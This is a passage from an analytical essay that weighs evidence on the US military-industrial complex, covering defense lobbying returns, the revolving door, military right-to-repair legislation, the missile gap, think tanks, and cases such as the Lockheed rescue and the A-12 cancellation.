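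Ağca and Igan tried to rule out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the companies with lobbyists were simply the ones able to expand quickly. In that case, the gains from lobbying should have been largest among big, well-run firms. Instead, they were largest among smaller firms, firms with poor operating results and firms near the Pentagon, and on contracts that received less scrutiny. Ağca and Igan conclude that the evidence mostly favors political connections over merit. I find this suggestive, but small firms may also have the most to learn from lobbyists about writing a winning bid, and Ağca and Igan accept that they can't exclude this.

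At most, the study supports the weak version of the military-industrial complex thesis. Terrorism and the president's response to it determined how much the budget grew, and connections may have affected who received the money.

Two other studies estimate the size of the effect, though both cover federal contracts in general. Cox (2023), in *Lobbying for government appropriations*, estimates that lobbying raises total contract spending by $8.8 billion a year, or 3.2%. This is one of the few estimates of lobbying's effect on total spending on contracts rather than on which companies win them, but its accuracy depends on a model of how companies compete. Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022), in *Agency independence, campaign contributions, and favouritism in US federal government contracting*, find that raising a company's donations from $10,000 to $5 million increases the risk of favoritism by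 a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect for a 500-fold increase. The effect was larger in agencies with less protection from politicians, and political appointees scrutinized donors' contracts less.

### The 450,000% return

Critics of the industry cite a much more dramatic number. Public Citizen's *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment* (2022) counts $10.2 million in defense-sector donations to members of the two armed services committees who voted in June 2022 to raise the Pentagon's budget above the president's request. The Senate committee's increase was $45 billion, or about $4,400 for each dollar donated.

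The 450,000% figure assumes Congress would have added nothing without the donations. If it would have added $44 billion anyway, the donations bought $1 billion. If it would have added the full $45 billion, they bought nothing, yet the calculation would still produce the same figure. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier and inflation was near 9%, so members had other reasons to vote for more money.

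The figure also depends on what is counted. Including a year of the industry's lobbying, more than $120 million, cuts it to about 35,000%. Public Citizen itself estimates that only about half the Pentagon budget goes to contractors, and that money is revenue rather than profit. The law sets no limit on lobbying budgets, so if a dollar really returned $4,400, it is hard to see why companies would spend only three cents on lobbying per $100 of contracts.

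Public Citizen offers better evidence by comparing members according to how they voted. Those who voted for the increase had received $151,722 on average, 3.5 times the $42,967 average for those who voted no. Part of that gap comes from combining the two chambers, since senators receive far more than representatives and 25 of the 26 senators on the committee voted yes. Within the House committee, the averages were about $71,000 and $42,000, a ratio of 1.7.

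Some of the remaining gap must come from donors giving to members who already agreed with them or held senior posts. The main sponsors of the House increase were Elaine Luria of Virginia and Jared Golden of Maine. Luria had received $127,743 and Golden $3,473. Both represented people who build or operate warships.

Ratios of contracts to lobbying have the same flaw. *The Market for Political Influence* calculates that firms received $63 in federal contracts for every dollar they spent on lobbying, and that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon received over $600 per dollar. It notes that these figures partly reflect which companies choose to lobby. Lockheed Martin's ratio also reflects its position as the only maker of the F-35, which it would still hold if it stopped lobbying.

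### Former officials on the payroll

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts oversee. In 2021 GAO reported that 14 of the largest defense contractors had employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials in 2019 who had recently left the Pentagon. In a 2023 report for the Quincy Institute, William Hartung and Dillon Fisher found that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who had retired in the previous five years went to work for the arms industry. They defined such work broadly, counting consultants, advisers to small companies and people at investment firms.

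Lobbyists have often worked in government too. Taxpayers for Common Sense found that 627 of the 869 people who lobbied on defense in the 2022 cycle had worked for Congress or a federal agency, a count that includes former interns.

Critics think officials go easy on companies that might hire them later, and that officials who do move to industry get favors from their former colleagues. The companies answer that few people understand a nuclear submarine or the rules for buying one, and most who do have worked for the government. A former official can have this expertise and also take part in the favoritism critics describe.

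Several studies find that these connections benefit companies. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, which covers many countries, finds that having former military personnel from the buying country in a company's management raises the value of its defense contracts by around 40% (88% for high-ranking officers and 26% for lower ranks). Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) found that a company's shares rose more than overall market movements would predict when a president named one of its former executives to a senior Pentagon post. Shares also rose when a company hired a former official. Shares of close competitors did not move, so investors were expecting help for one company rather than a bigger defense budget for all of them.

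But investors will pay for expertise as readily as for favors, and a general knows more about future plans than a major. Distinguishing expertise from favors requires evidence on when the benefit appears and what happens to it once the contacts are gone.

If officials favor future employers, the favors would be expected to come before they leave government. One well-documented case is that of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force acquisition official who joined Boeing in 2003 and pleaded guilty the next year to negotiating the job while still overseeing Boeing's business. She admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate for a lease of tanker aircraft, as a parting gift to the company. She went to prison, and the Air Force never leased the tankers. Her case shows that such favors happen, but not that they are common. GAO estimated that at least 422 former officials could have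 been working in 2006 on contracts related to their old agencies, but found only nine who could have been working on contracts they had overseen.

If companies are paying for knowledge, a former official should keep most of his or her value when friends in government leave. The best evidence on this concerns congressional lobbyists rather than officers, and Ağca and Igan's 2015 draft cites two studies of them. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost significant revenue when that senator left office. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that lobbyists switch subjects when the politicians they know change committees, which subject specialists would not do for that reason. So contacts matter a great deal, at least in Congress. These studies don't show that the contacts lead to worse decisions,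 which would require comparing how well the resulting contracts turned out.

Former officials have also been moving into investment firms. In December 2023 the New York Times identified at least 50 former Pentagon and national security officials working in venture capital or private equity firms with defense investments, most of whom had left government in the previous five years. Mark Esper, who had been Raytheon's chief lobbyist before becoming Army secretary and then defense secretary, joined one such firm. The incentives differ from those of a job at Lockheed Martin because a single Pentagon contract barely changes the value of a large prime contractor but can multiply the value of a start-up, and the investor owns a share of the start-up. But these investors often want the Pentagon to open its programs to new bidders, which would weaken the established contractors.

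### The right to repair

The clearest recent test of contractors' influence in Congress concerns repair data, which the Pentagon failed to secure for the F-35 and many other weapons. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a right-to-repair provision by Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, to its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2026. With some exceptions, the provision would have barred the Pentagon from signing a contract unless the company agreed to provide the data needed to operate and maintain the equipment.

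The provision had unusual support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the Army to seek such terms in its contracts. The White House backed the provision's "intent" but asked to refine the wording. In a statement reported by Fox News, Warren and Sheehy also listed the Army and Navy secretaries and small businesses among its supporters.

Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* (2025) describes the campaign against the repair provision. The Aerospace Industries Association said the provision would "cripple innovation" by forcing companies to share designs they had paid for themselves. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, warned that commercial firms would stop selling to the Pentagon rather than give up their "crown jewels". This is a reasonable worry about a blanket rule, and GAO had raised a similar one about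 asking for too much data. The trade groups preferred a House provision under which companies would supply the data "as a service". POGO objected that a subscription might fail in wartime, or if the supplier went out of business, and that connecting to it from the field could reveal where troops were.

Both chambers had passed some version of military right-to-repair reform. Congressional leaders then settled the final text in private and dropped both the Senate's mandate and the House version, as Techdirt's *Our Corrupt Congress Just Quietly Killed Military Right To Repair Reforms* reports. The Pentagon can still negotiate for data in individual contracts, but the law does not require it to.

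Isaac Bowers of the consumer group U.S. PIRG told The Intercept (2025) that contractors had "pressed hard" to have the provisions removed. They certainly had, and the result suited them better than the Senate text. But the talks were secret, so no one outside them knows whether the lobbying decided the outcome. The chairman of the House committee had said in July that his own side's language needed more work, and negotiators who can't reconcile two texts often drop both. I think the lobbying probably mattered, because it was odd to change nothing when both chambers and the Pentagon wanted some change.

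If it did matter, the outcome only partly fits the theory of a military-industrial complex, because the Pentagon's leaders and the arms companies were on opposite sides. Lobbying reports that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) publicized in March also show that John Deere, Garmin and Philips lobbied on the bill, and that some of the companies involved lobbied specifically on repair. John Deere makes tractors and has fought farmers over repair for years, so it may have cared more about the precedent than about the Army.

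The provision returned in 2026. Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved a 2027 bill on June 4 with a repair amendment by Pat Harrigan, a Republican. The Senate committee's draft again included Warren and Sheehy's language, which Stars and Stripes (2026) reports would make companies share parts and technical data, and let the military hire other firms for repairs during wartime. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reported that the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer wrote in July that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems. Congress had not passed the 2027 act by December 5, 2026, so its leaders could still remove the repair language in private, as they had the year before.

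## Industry influence on threat assessments and strategy

The strong version of the thesis requires that contractors influence which enemies the country prepares to fight, not just the terms of their contracts, as when they keep a repair clause out of a defense bill. Gibbs's *The military–industrial complex in a globalized context* (2012) argues that the armed services and their suppliers constantly look for threats to justify their budgets, and that they overstate or invent many of them. Palley's *The military-industrial complex as a variety of capitalism and threat to democracy* (2024) argues that the industry's interests have shaped how American society as a whole understands foreign dangers.

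Threat inflation means describing a foreign danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Most alleged cases are hard to judge because nobody learns how large the danger really was. The missile gap of 1957–1961 is an exception, because the United States eventually counted the Soviet missiles.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and by November it had launched the first two satellites. In December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). They lowered later forecasts, but only gradually. Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011, compare the forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets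 turned out to have:

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts' main mistake was to assume that because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, they would deploy it widely. The missile was clumsy, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The CIA later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts reasoned that the missiles might be in the areas not yet photographed. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the flights ended.

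Satellites slowly replaced the planes. The first usable pictures came in August 1960 and showed no ICBM sites. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the great Soviet missile force was a bluff. Photographs taken that June and July showed two launch complexes, and in September the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

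The clearest link to a contractor is Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Lanphier had once been an assistant to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary. In August 1958 the two men told CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency was underestimating the Soviets. Dulles had counted six Soviet ICBM tests. *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* cited two sources that put the number at about 55 and about 80. An expert panel later counted only 10 tests up to that November.

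Eisenhower was unimpressed by Lanphier's claims. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records him telling Symington that Lanphier could not have seen fully evaluated intelligence, and that some people had made a similar mistake about Soviet bombers two years earlier. Time reported that Eisenhower privately suspected missile makers of stirring up demand for bigger programs. Lanphier's claims did not change the official figures, and two days after the meeting Dulles gave a Senate subcommittee the same numbers as before. The claims were more useful to Symington, who later accused the administration of lowering the estimates to balance the budget, according to a newspaper report headlined *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says*. As that charge suggests, a president trying to hold down spending also has an interest in the estimates.

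In 1957 the Security Resources Panel, known as the Gaither panel after its first chairman, warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It proposed raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The steering committee listed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* included men from Bell Telephone Laboratories and Airborne Instruments Laboratories, which both did military work, but also a college president and the head of the Brookings Institution. The panel took its figures on Soviet strength from the intelligence agencies. It also wanted fallout shelters across the country, from which missile makers had little to gain.

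### How much of the error was self-interest

The Air Force forecast 185 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, when many officials expected the missile gap to be most dangerous. That forecast was within the range that the other agencies accepted. Even the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, accepted the bottom of the range, 140, which was 35 times the true number. Because agencies with opposing interests shared such a large error, it probably came mostly from poor evidence.

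Self-interest is easier to see in the longer forecasts. In August 1960 the Army and Navy predicted that the Soviets would have 200 ICBMs by mid-1963, CIA director Allen Dulles predicted 400, and the Air Force predicted 700. Dulles's forecast was too high by about 309 and the Air Force's by about 609. The CIA did not buy missiles, so its error is a rough measure of how far off a forecast could be from lack of evidence alone. By that measure, roughly half of the Air Force's error needs another explanation, and its wish for more missiles is the obvious candidate. The calculation is crude, because pressure from senators may have raised the CIA's number, and the Army and Navy had their own reasons to guess low.

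British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately. But they did poorly on shorter-range missiles, so having no stake in the Pentagon's budget did not guarantee accurate forecasts.

The Air Force's conduct also suggests bias. It briefed senior officials on a long list of suspected launch sites without giving the other agencies the supporting data. When a joint group examined about 95 possible sites in 1960, it could confirm only one, the known test range. In June 1961 the Air Force was still forecasting 1,450 launchers by mid-1966.

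Both histories come from the CIA, which had reason to blame thin evidence and the Air Force rather than its own judgment. But a note drafted in February 1961 by Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates, supports them. Kent called the evidence on Soviet deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof that Siberia was not full of hidden ICBMs came only in late 1961.

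### What the country bought anyway

The missile gap in 1961 favored the United States. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists 42 American ICBMs and 80 submarine-launched Polaris missiles in the middle of that year, when the Soviets had four launchers. Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, believed the Soviets had 25 to 50 by the time he wrote. He still recommended a force of 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 Polaris missiles by 1967. The Navy and Air Force together wanted nearly twice as many long-range missiles as he did, which would have cost about $10 billion more over five years.

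Some caution made sense, since a missile ordered in 1961 would take about two years to arrive and nobody knew what the Soviets would build by then. But Taylor reports in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that most of the advisers who reviewed McNamara's plan thought it exceeded what they could justify "on purely military grounds".

In a 1963 paper that the State Department has since published, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen noted that the planned number of long-range missiles had stayed at around 2,000 over three successive budgets, while the list of urgent Soviet targets shrank from 1,225 to 750. The Pentagon had changed its justification each year, saying first that the missiles were for attacking Soviet forces, then for limiting damage to the United States, and finally for guaranteeing that a Soviet attack would bring the destruction of Soviet society.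 Kaysen suggested that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara might simply have judged this to be the smallest force that the services would accept. Kaysen also worried about giving Barry Goldwater's supporters on the right something to attack.

So the buildup outlasted the threat that helped start it, as the strong version predicts. But the pressure Kaysen described came from generals and voters. Missile makers profited from that pressure and, as far as these papers show, didn't have to do much.

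### Advisers, analysts and think tanks

Contractors can influence threat assessments more quietly by supplying the experts. A panel named for Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft advised Dulles on Soviet missiles. Its other members in 1959 included military officers and William Perry, then at the electronics company Sylvania. The panel's findings do not suggest that its industry members exaggerated the threat. In August 1959 it concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, because the Soviets had carried out only 25 tests when the panel had expected 30 to 40. In September 1961, a later Hyland panel advised the government to substantially downgrade the threat.

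Contractors' engineers also explained to CIA analysts what building a missile force involves. The analysts calculated from this that 500 Soviet ICBMs would require up to half a million construction workers. They struggled to explain why they could find so few traces of those workers, which gave them a reason to doubt their own forecast. One panel proves little about advisers in general, but this one shows that including industry members does not guarantee an alarming assessment.

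Think tanks differ because their reports reach the public and they depend on donors. In *The Military-Industrial Complex and US Military Spending After 9/11*, the political scientist Ronald Cox (2014) describes how the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 1986 that much of its funding came from 26 Pentagon suppliers and eight oil firms. Two years later, as the Soviet threat was fading, the center urged the government to prepare for war with "maverick regimes" in the developing world. This argument gave the Pentagon a reason to keep weapons designed to fight the Soviets. The argument had some basis, since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

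In a 2023 brief for the Quincy Institute, Ben Freeman counted how often newspapers cited think tanks in articles about American military involvement in Ukraine. Think tanks with funding from defense contractors received 85% of the mentions. But 21 of the 27 think tanks whose donors Freeman could identify took such money, so they would have received 78% even if newspapers had cited all 27 equally often.

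Freeman's brief did not claim that the money caused the think tanks' opinions, and the Quincy Institute, which published it, campaigns for a less military foreign policy. Companies presumably give to analysts who already agree with them. Such gifts can still affect a debate by helping one side hire more people and publish more. A better study would follow a think tank before and after a large donation and compare it with similar ones that received nothing.

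Since 2001, private companies have also taken over part of the government's intelligence work. Cox argues that these firms have a stake in continually finding new enemies. The incentive is real, but he does not identify any assessment that a contractor's staff changed.

### The campaign to enlarge NATO

In 1996 Bruce Jackson, then director of strategic planning at Lockheed Martin, founded a committee to promote the enlargement of NATO into Eastern Europe. Cox treats the committee as a central part of the company's effort to sell weapons abroad while the Pentagon was buying less. New members would have to replace their Soviet equipment, and Lockheed Martin made one possible replacement, the F-16 fighter.

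Industry had a plausible motive, but the timing weakens the claim that it caused NATO enlargement. President Clinton had said in January 1994 that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members but when and how. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had been asking to join, for reasons that had more to do with Russia than with American defense contractors. After they joined in 1999, Poland bought F-16s from Lockheed Martin, while the other two leased Swedish fighters.

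Jackson's committee may have made it easier to win Senate approval, which needed a two-thirds majority. A stronger claim would require evidence that the committee changed senators' votes, or that Clinton would have dropped the policy without it.

### Does spending follow threats?

Gibbs quotes the diplomat George Kennan's prediction that if the Soviet Union sank into the sea, the American military-industrial complex would have to carry on until "some other adversary could be invented". The Soviet Union later collapsed, so his prediction can be checked against subsequent military spending.

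Military spending fell after the Korean War, during the withdrawal from Vietnam and at the end of the Cold War. By Cox's figures, it fell from $550 billion in 1968 to $400 billion in 1975 in constant dollars, a cut of 27%. After the Cold War, it fell 17% under President George H. W. Bush and another 12% in Clinton's first term, or about 27% in total. Contractors could not prevent any of these cuts, and the timing of the cuts fits well with the explanation that threats drive military spending.

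Foreign threats do not easily explain how far American military spending fell after the Korean War and the Cold War. Kurth's encyclopedia entry *Military-Industrial Complex* notes that earlier American wars had ended in drastic cuts, whereas after Korea spending stayed at about 10% of national output. According to Cox, spending had returned to its Cold War average by 1998, adjusted for inflation, although no enemy remotely as strong as the Soviet Union existed. It then rose for three years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Cox attributes that rise partly to lobbying. The federal budget had also moved into surplus in 1998, which made every kind of spending easier to approve.

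The trend in military spending looks quite different as a share of the economy. The share fell below 3% in the late 1990s, and Palley puts it at 3.6% in 2023. The share measures the economic burden, but contractors' revenue depends on the dollar amount spent, so steady dollar spending could satisfy them even while the share declined.

The increases are just as hard to interpret. Spending jumped after the attacks of 2001 and by 2008 exceeded that of any Cold War year. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress added to the president's request. The 2026 war with Iran began when a large increase was already under way, following the funding law of July 2025. The Pentagon has requested $1.5 trillion, about 40% more than the 2025 total. The war may help that request pass Congress, but it can't explain the earlier increase.

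Comparing spending with threats has a deeper flaw, which a model that Palley uses makes clear. In an arms race, each country's spending depends partly on the other's. Suppose two rivals each spend 60 plus 40% of what the other spends. Both settle at 100, because 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 100. Now suppose that contractors persuade the first country to spend 21 more than before at any given level of rival spending. The new balance is 125 for the first country and 110 for its rival:

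125 = 81 + 0.4 × 110, and 110 = 60 + 0.4 × 125

The rival's spending has actually risen by 10. Someone who looked only at the totals would see the first country arming as a foreign threat grew, and might conclude that industry had no part in the buildup. Inflated fears can therefore cause some of the foreign spending that later seems to justify them.

### The case around September 11

Cox tries to avoid this problem by asking how the government interpreted a threat that nobody disputes. The September 11 attacks could have led mainly to police work and better intelligence. The Bush administration instead chose a global war that also targeted hostile states, above all Iraq, and Cox argues that the plan came from think tanks that took contractor money and had contractor executives on their boards. The Project for the New American Century had called for overthrowing Iraq's government, and several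 of its members took senior posts under Bush. The Center for Security Policy, which received a sixth of its funding from the defense industry, had long promoted missile defense.

Cox's best evidence is that weapons purchases did not match the threats. Intelligence agencies thought terrorists were far more likely to use ships, trucks or aircraft than long-range missiles, yet missile defense grew. The Pentagon also kept buying aircraft carriers and stealth fighters, which were of little use against insurgents. Cox concludes that the military-industrial complex explains the choice of weapons better than realism, the theory that states respond mainly to their rivals' power.

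A realist can accept most of this. As Cox acknowledges, realism that looks only at the balance of power does not claim to predict which weapons a country buys. Another version holds that domestic institutions can determine how a state responds to a danger. Realists can add that the United States was also preparing for China and other large states, against which carriers and fighters matter. Cox also reports that operations and maintenance, which pays for running wars, was among the biggest sources of budget growth. Missile defense received $7.8 billion in 2010, little more than 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

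The realist reply works less well for the invasion of Iraq, because Iraq had not attacked the United States. But the evidence that contractors wanted that war is thin, and it again rests heavily on Jackson, who helped found a committee for the "liberation" of Iraq in 2002. Cox himself reports that a senior White House official invited Jackson to discuss the committee, and that Jackson admitted knowing little about Iraq. This looks more like an administration recruiting support for its own policy than a company dictating one. Kurth finds that the evidence mostly contradicts the idea that the complex pushes the country into wars, because the military services have usually been more interested in getting new weapons than in using them.

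Cox's evidence is therefore stronger for industry influence over how the government spent the new money than for influence over the decision to fight. The shared members and donors prove that officials had access to these ideas, but not that officials would have chosen differently without them. The same gap weakened Mills's account of the power elite.

### Sincere belief and deliberate exaggeration

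Rosen thought that shared belief mattered more than crude lobbying, and that people in the complex unconsciously distort the facts because of their interests. For example, an officer who has spent twenty years on missiles might read an unclear photograph as a launch site. A company and a senator with a factory to protect then readily agree with him, and all three can honestly say that they saw the danger before they considered their interests.

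The missile gap fits this account fairly well. Air Force officers put their high numbers into secret estimates as well as public speeches, which they would have had little reason to do if they were deceiving only the public. This does not prove that they believed the numbers, because the services also used secret estimates to argue for money inside the government.

Researchers can detect bias by comparing people who have the same evidence but different interests, such as the Air Force and the Army in 1960. This comparison can't distinguish liars from sincere believers, since both will give the higher estimate and may resist correction. A private letter admitting exaggeration would settle a particular case, but neither sincere believers nor careful liars write such letters.

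Better evidence can correct honest mistakes in threat assessments and limit dishonest claims, while exposing liars helps only if someone is lying. Satellite photographs did more to end belief in the missile gap than any accusation of bad faith. But photographs could only show how many launchers the Soviets had, and much of the disagreement between the Air Force and the CIA was about what the Soviets intended to do.

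## Tests of who depends on whom

When a contractor and the government want the same thing, as they did for much of the missile buildup of the 1960s, it is hard to tell which is leading. Cases where they disagree are more useful. If the government backs down because it needs the company's product, it is the dependent party, at least in that dispute. The company was evidently depending on the government if it loses its contracts and has nobody else to sell to.

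### Three accounts of the relationship

Gordon Adams's iron triangle and William Hartung's work on arms companies describe capture, in which contractors gain power over the officials and legislators who are supposed to control them. If they are right, we would expect the government to usually rescue a large contractor in trouble and be lenient with one that cheats.

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, argued in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) that the Pentagon controlled its contractors rather than the other way around. In his view, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara had become the head office of an enormous industrial enterprise, and a company like Lockheed resembled one of its divisions. The Pentagon decided what contractors made, in what quantity and at what price, and it supplied much of their capital. Because head offices sometimes close divisions, Melman's account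 allows individual companies to fail as long as the enterprise as a whole keeps growing.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought the line between the government and its big contractors was mostly fictional. Acquisition Talk's *Are defense firms really public firms?* (2018) recounts his 1969 New York Times article, which called it folly for these contractors to claim to be private corporations. Harvey Sapolsky has made the related argument that they are private arsenals. They have shareholders, but they do the work that government arsenals and navy yards once did and enjoy similar political protection. On this view, the government will protect the factories and design teams it needs without caring much who owns them.

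The accounts differ most clearly over who should bear the losses:

| Account | What should happen to a large contractor in trouble | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The government saves the company and its shareholders | Large contractors fail and the government lets them |
| State management | The government does whatever suits its own plans | Officials want to punish a company and find that they can't |
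| Private arsenals | The factories and engineers survive, perhaps under new owners | The military loses a capability it still wants because a company failed |

Melman's account is the hardest to refute, since one can describe almost any rescue as a head office supporting a useful division.

### Curtiss-Wright, Lockheed and the A-12

During the Second World War, Curtiss-Wright, which made aircraft, engines and propellers, was second only to General Motors in the value of its military contracts. Within fifteen years of the war, it had stopped making complete aircraft and dropped out of the competition for major jet engines. In 1948 the Air Force ordered the company's XF-87 jet fighter, then cancelled the order within months because it preferred Northrop's F-89. Curtiss-Wright's main jet engine of the 1950s, a version of a British design, arrived late and delayed the fighter that needed it.

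In a 2000 article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, Eugene Gholz, who wrote with Sapolsky about surplus weapons plants, tested whether the military-industrial complex thesis or three other explanations could account for this decline. He concluded that the thesis could not. Under the thesis, a company with that much wartime business should have had political allies who could secure it a follow-on contract, but any allies it had did not prevent its decline.

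The Pentagon had excellent alternatives to Curtiss-Wright. At least half a dozen other companies could design a fighter, and General Electric and Pratt & Whitney were building better jet engines. Curtiss-Wright could still sell piston engines to airlines, and this income may have made its managers slow to invest in jets. Neither side needed the other very much, so they gradually did less business together.

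The private-arsenal account explains Curtiss-Wright's loss of contracts better than the capture account does. The government owned the plant in Columbus, Ohio, where Curtiss-Wright made aircraft, and in 1950 North American Aviation took it over and kept making military aircraft there. A defender of the capture account can correctly reply that the contracts went to other arms companies, so the industry as a whole lost nothing, but this reply gives up the claim that size protects a contractor.

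Lockheed was the largest defense contractor when it nearly went bankrupt in 1971. It had lost heavily on the C-5A transport and, after a long dispute, accepted a $200 million loss in return for a contract that reimbursed its further costs. It was also developing a civilian airliner, the TriStar, with engines from Rolls-Royce, which collapsed in February 1971. The British government would continue the engine program only if Washington ensured that Lockheed survived to buy the engines.

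Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed. The bill passed the House by 192 votes to 189 and the Senate by 49 to 48. The company eventually repaid the banks, and the government collected roughly $30 million in fees.

Ordinary special-interest politics explains the Lockheed loan guarantee about as well as any theory of the defense industry, although it looks at first like the best example of capture on record. The guarantee saved an airliner, which the Pentagon did not need. Senator William Proxmire and other opponents pointed out that a bankruptcy court could keep Lockheed's military production going. When Proxmire pressed Treasury Secretary John Connally on whether Lockheed would perform, Connally replied that the point was to keep 31,000 people in work. Lockheed's lack of alternatives helped it, because everyone could see that it would go bankrupt without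 the guarantee, with large losses for its workers, its banks and an allied government. The bill would have failed if one senator had switched from yes to no.

Twenty years later the Pentagon refused to rescue the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were developing for the Navy's carriers under a fixed-price contract. By 1990 it was overweight, late and far over budget. The companies wanted the government to change the terms and pay more of the cost, much as it had for the C-5A. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said nobody could tell him the aircraft's final cost, and in January 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract for default, ten days before the Gulf War began.

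The Navy could do without the A-12 because its existing attack aircraft still flew, it could buy a larger version of the F/A-18 fighter, and the Soviet threat that had justified the A-12 was disappearing. The companies had other work but no other customer for the A-12.

The cancellation was quick, but the dispute over money lasted 23 years. The government had paid about $2.7 billion and demanded half of it back. The companies sued, arguing among other things that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth from earlier secret programs. The courts could not examine that argument without exposing military secrets, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit, with neither able to collect. In 2014 they settled for $400 million, paid in kind. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, supplied three electronic-warfare jets, and General Dynamics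 gave the Navy a credit on a destroyer.

The government was therefore able to end a program and make its contractors absorb large losses, which is evidence against the capture account. But the Navy never stopped buying from either company. In 1992 it chose McDonnell Douglas to build a larger version of the F/A-18, so one of the two contractors it had accused of default received the replacement order. This fits Melman's account of the Pentagon as a head office, in this case moving work within a division.

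### Lighter penalties for the largest contractors

Famous conflicts are a small and possibly unusual sample. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) examines many smaller ones, measuring how share prices reacted to press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military procurement. It uses abnormal returns, as Luechinger and Moser did for Pentagon appointments. If a share that normally follows the market falls 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −4%.

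The average abnormal return was clearly negative, so investors expected fraud to cost the companies something. But the losses were smaller for the 100 largest defense contractors than for the rest, even after Karpoff and his coauthors adjusted for firm size. That adjustment matters because the same fine hurts a small company more.

Influence could produce this pattern, but so could the difficulty of banning a company that nobody can replace, even if it has never hired a lobbyist. Comparing large contractors that have close rivals with those that have none could help separate the two explanations. If influence explains the pattern, both groups should receive light penalties. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from the penalties the government eventually imposes.

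Counts of punishments support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. POGO's *Drawing a Bead on Contractor Misconduct* reports that about 7% of the more than 2,100 resolved cases in its contractor misconduct database were criminal prosecutions, and that an employee went to jail in about 2%. One contractor, L-3, had 15 entries since 2007, six of them for contract fraud, and had paid more than $45 million. The government's harshest step was to briefly suspend one L-3 unit in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Contracting Fraud* notes that the Pentagon's own fraud report for 2013–2017 named nine firms that it had barred or suspended. Neither source compares large contractors with small ones accused of the same misconduct, which would be needed to show that large contractors receive special treatment.

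### The threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts

In June 2025 President Donald Trump fell out publicly with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and suggested that the government could save money by ending its contracts with Musk's companies. SpaceX's contracts were worth roughly $22 billion. According to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*, based on a Reuters report, the White House told the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of the contracts so it would be ready to retaliate.

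The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, reviewed SpaceX's contracts. On 9 June one of its officials asked the agencies to fill in a "scorecard" giving the value of each contract and whether any competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. In the terms of the bargaining model, officials were measuring the government's outside option for each contract. They decided that most of the contracts were too important to cancel.

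Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump-Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025) reports that the main alternative to SpaceX, United Launch Alliance's new Vulcan rocket, had not yet flown a military mission. Vulcan's certification had taken so long that the Space Force had moved two GPS satellites to SpaceX's Falcon 9, the second of which launched on 30 May, days before Trump and Musk's quarrel. In a letter to the administration, Warren quoted a description of SpaceX's Dragon capsule as the only American vessel able to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Ten years earlier, SpaceX had been the newcomer that ended a monopoly on Air Force launches.

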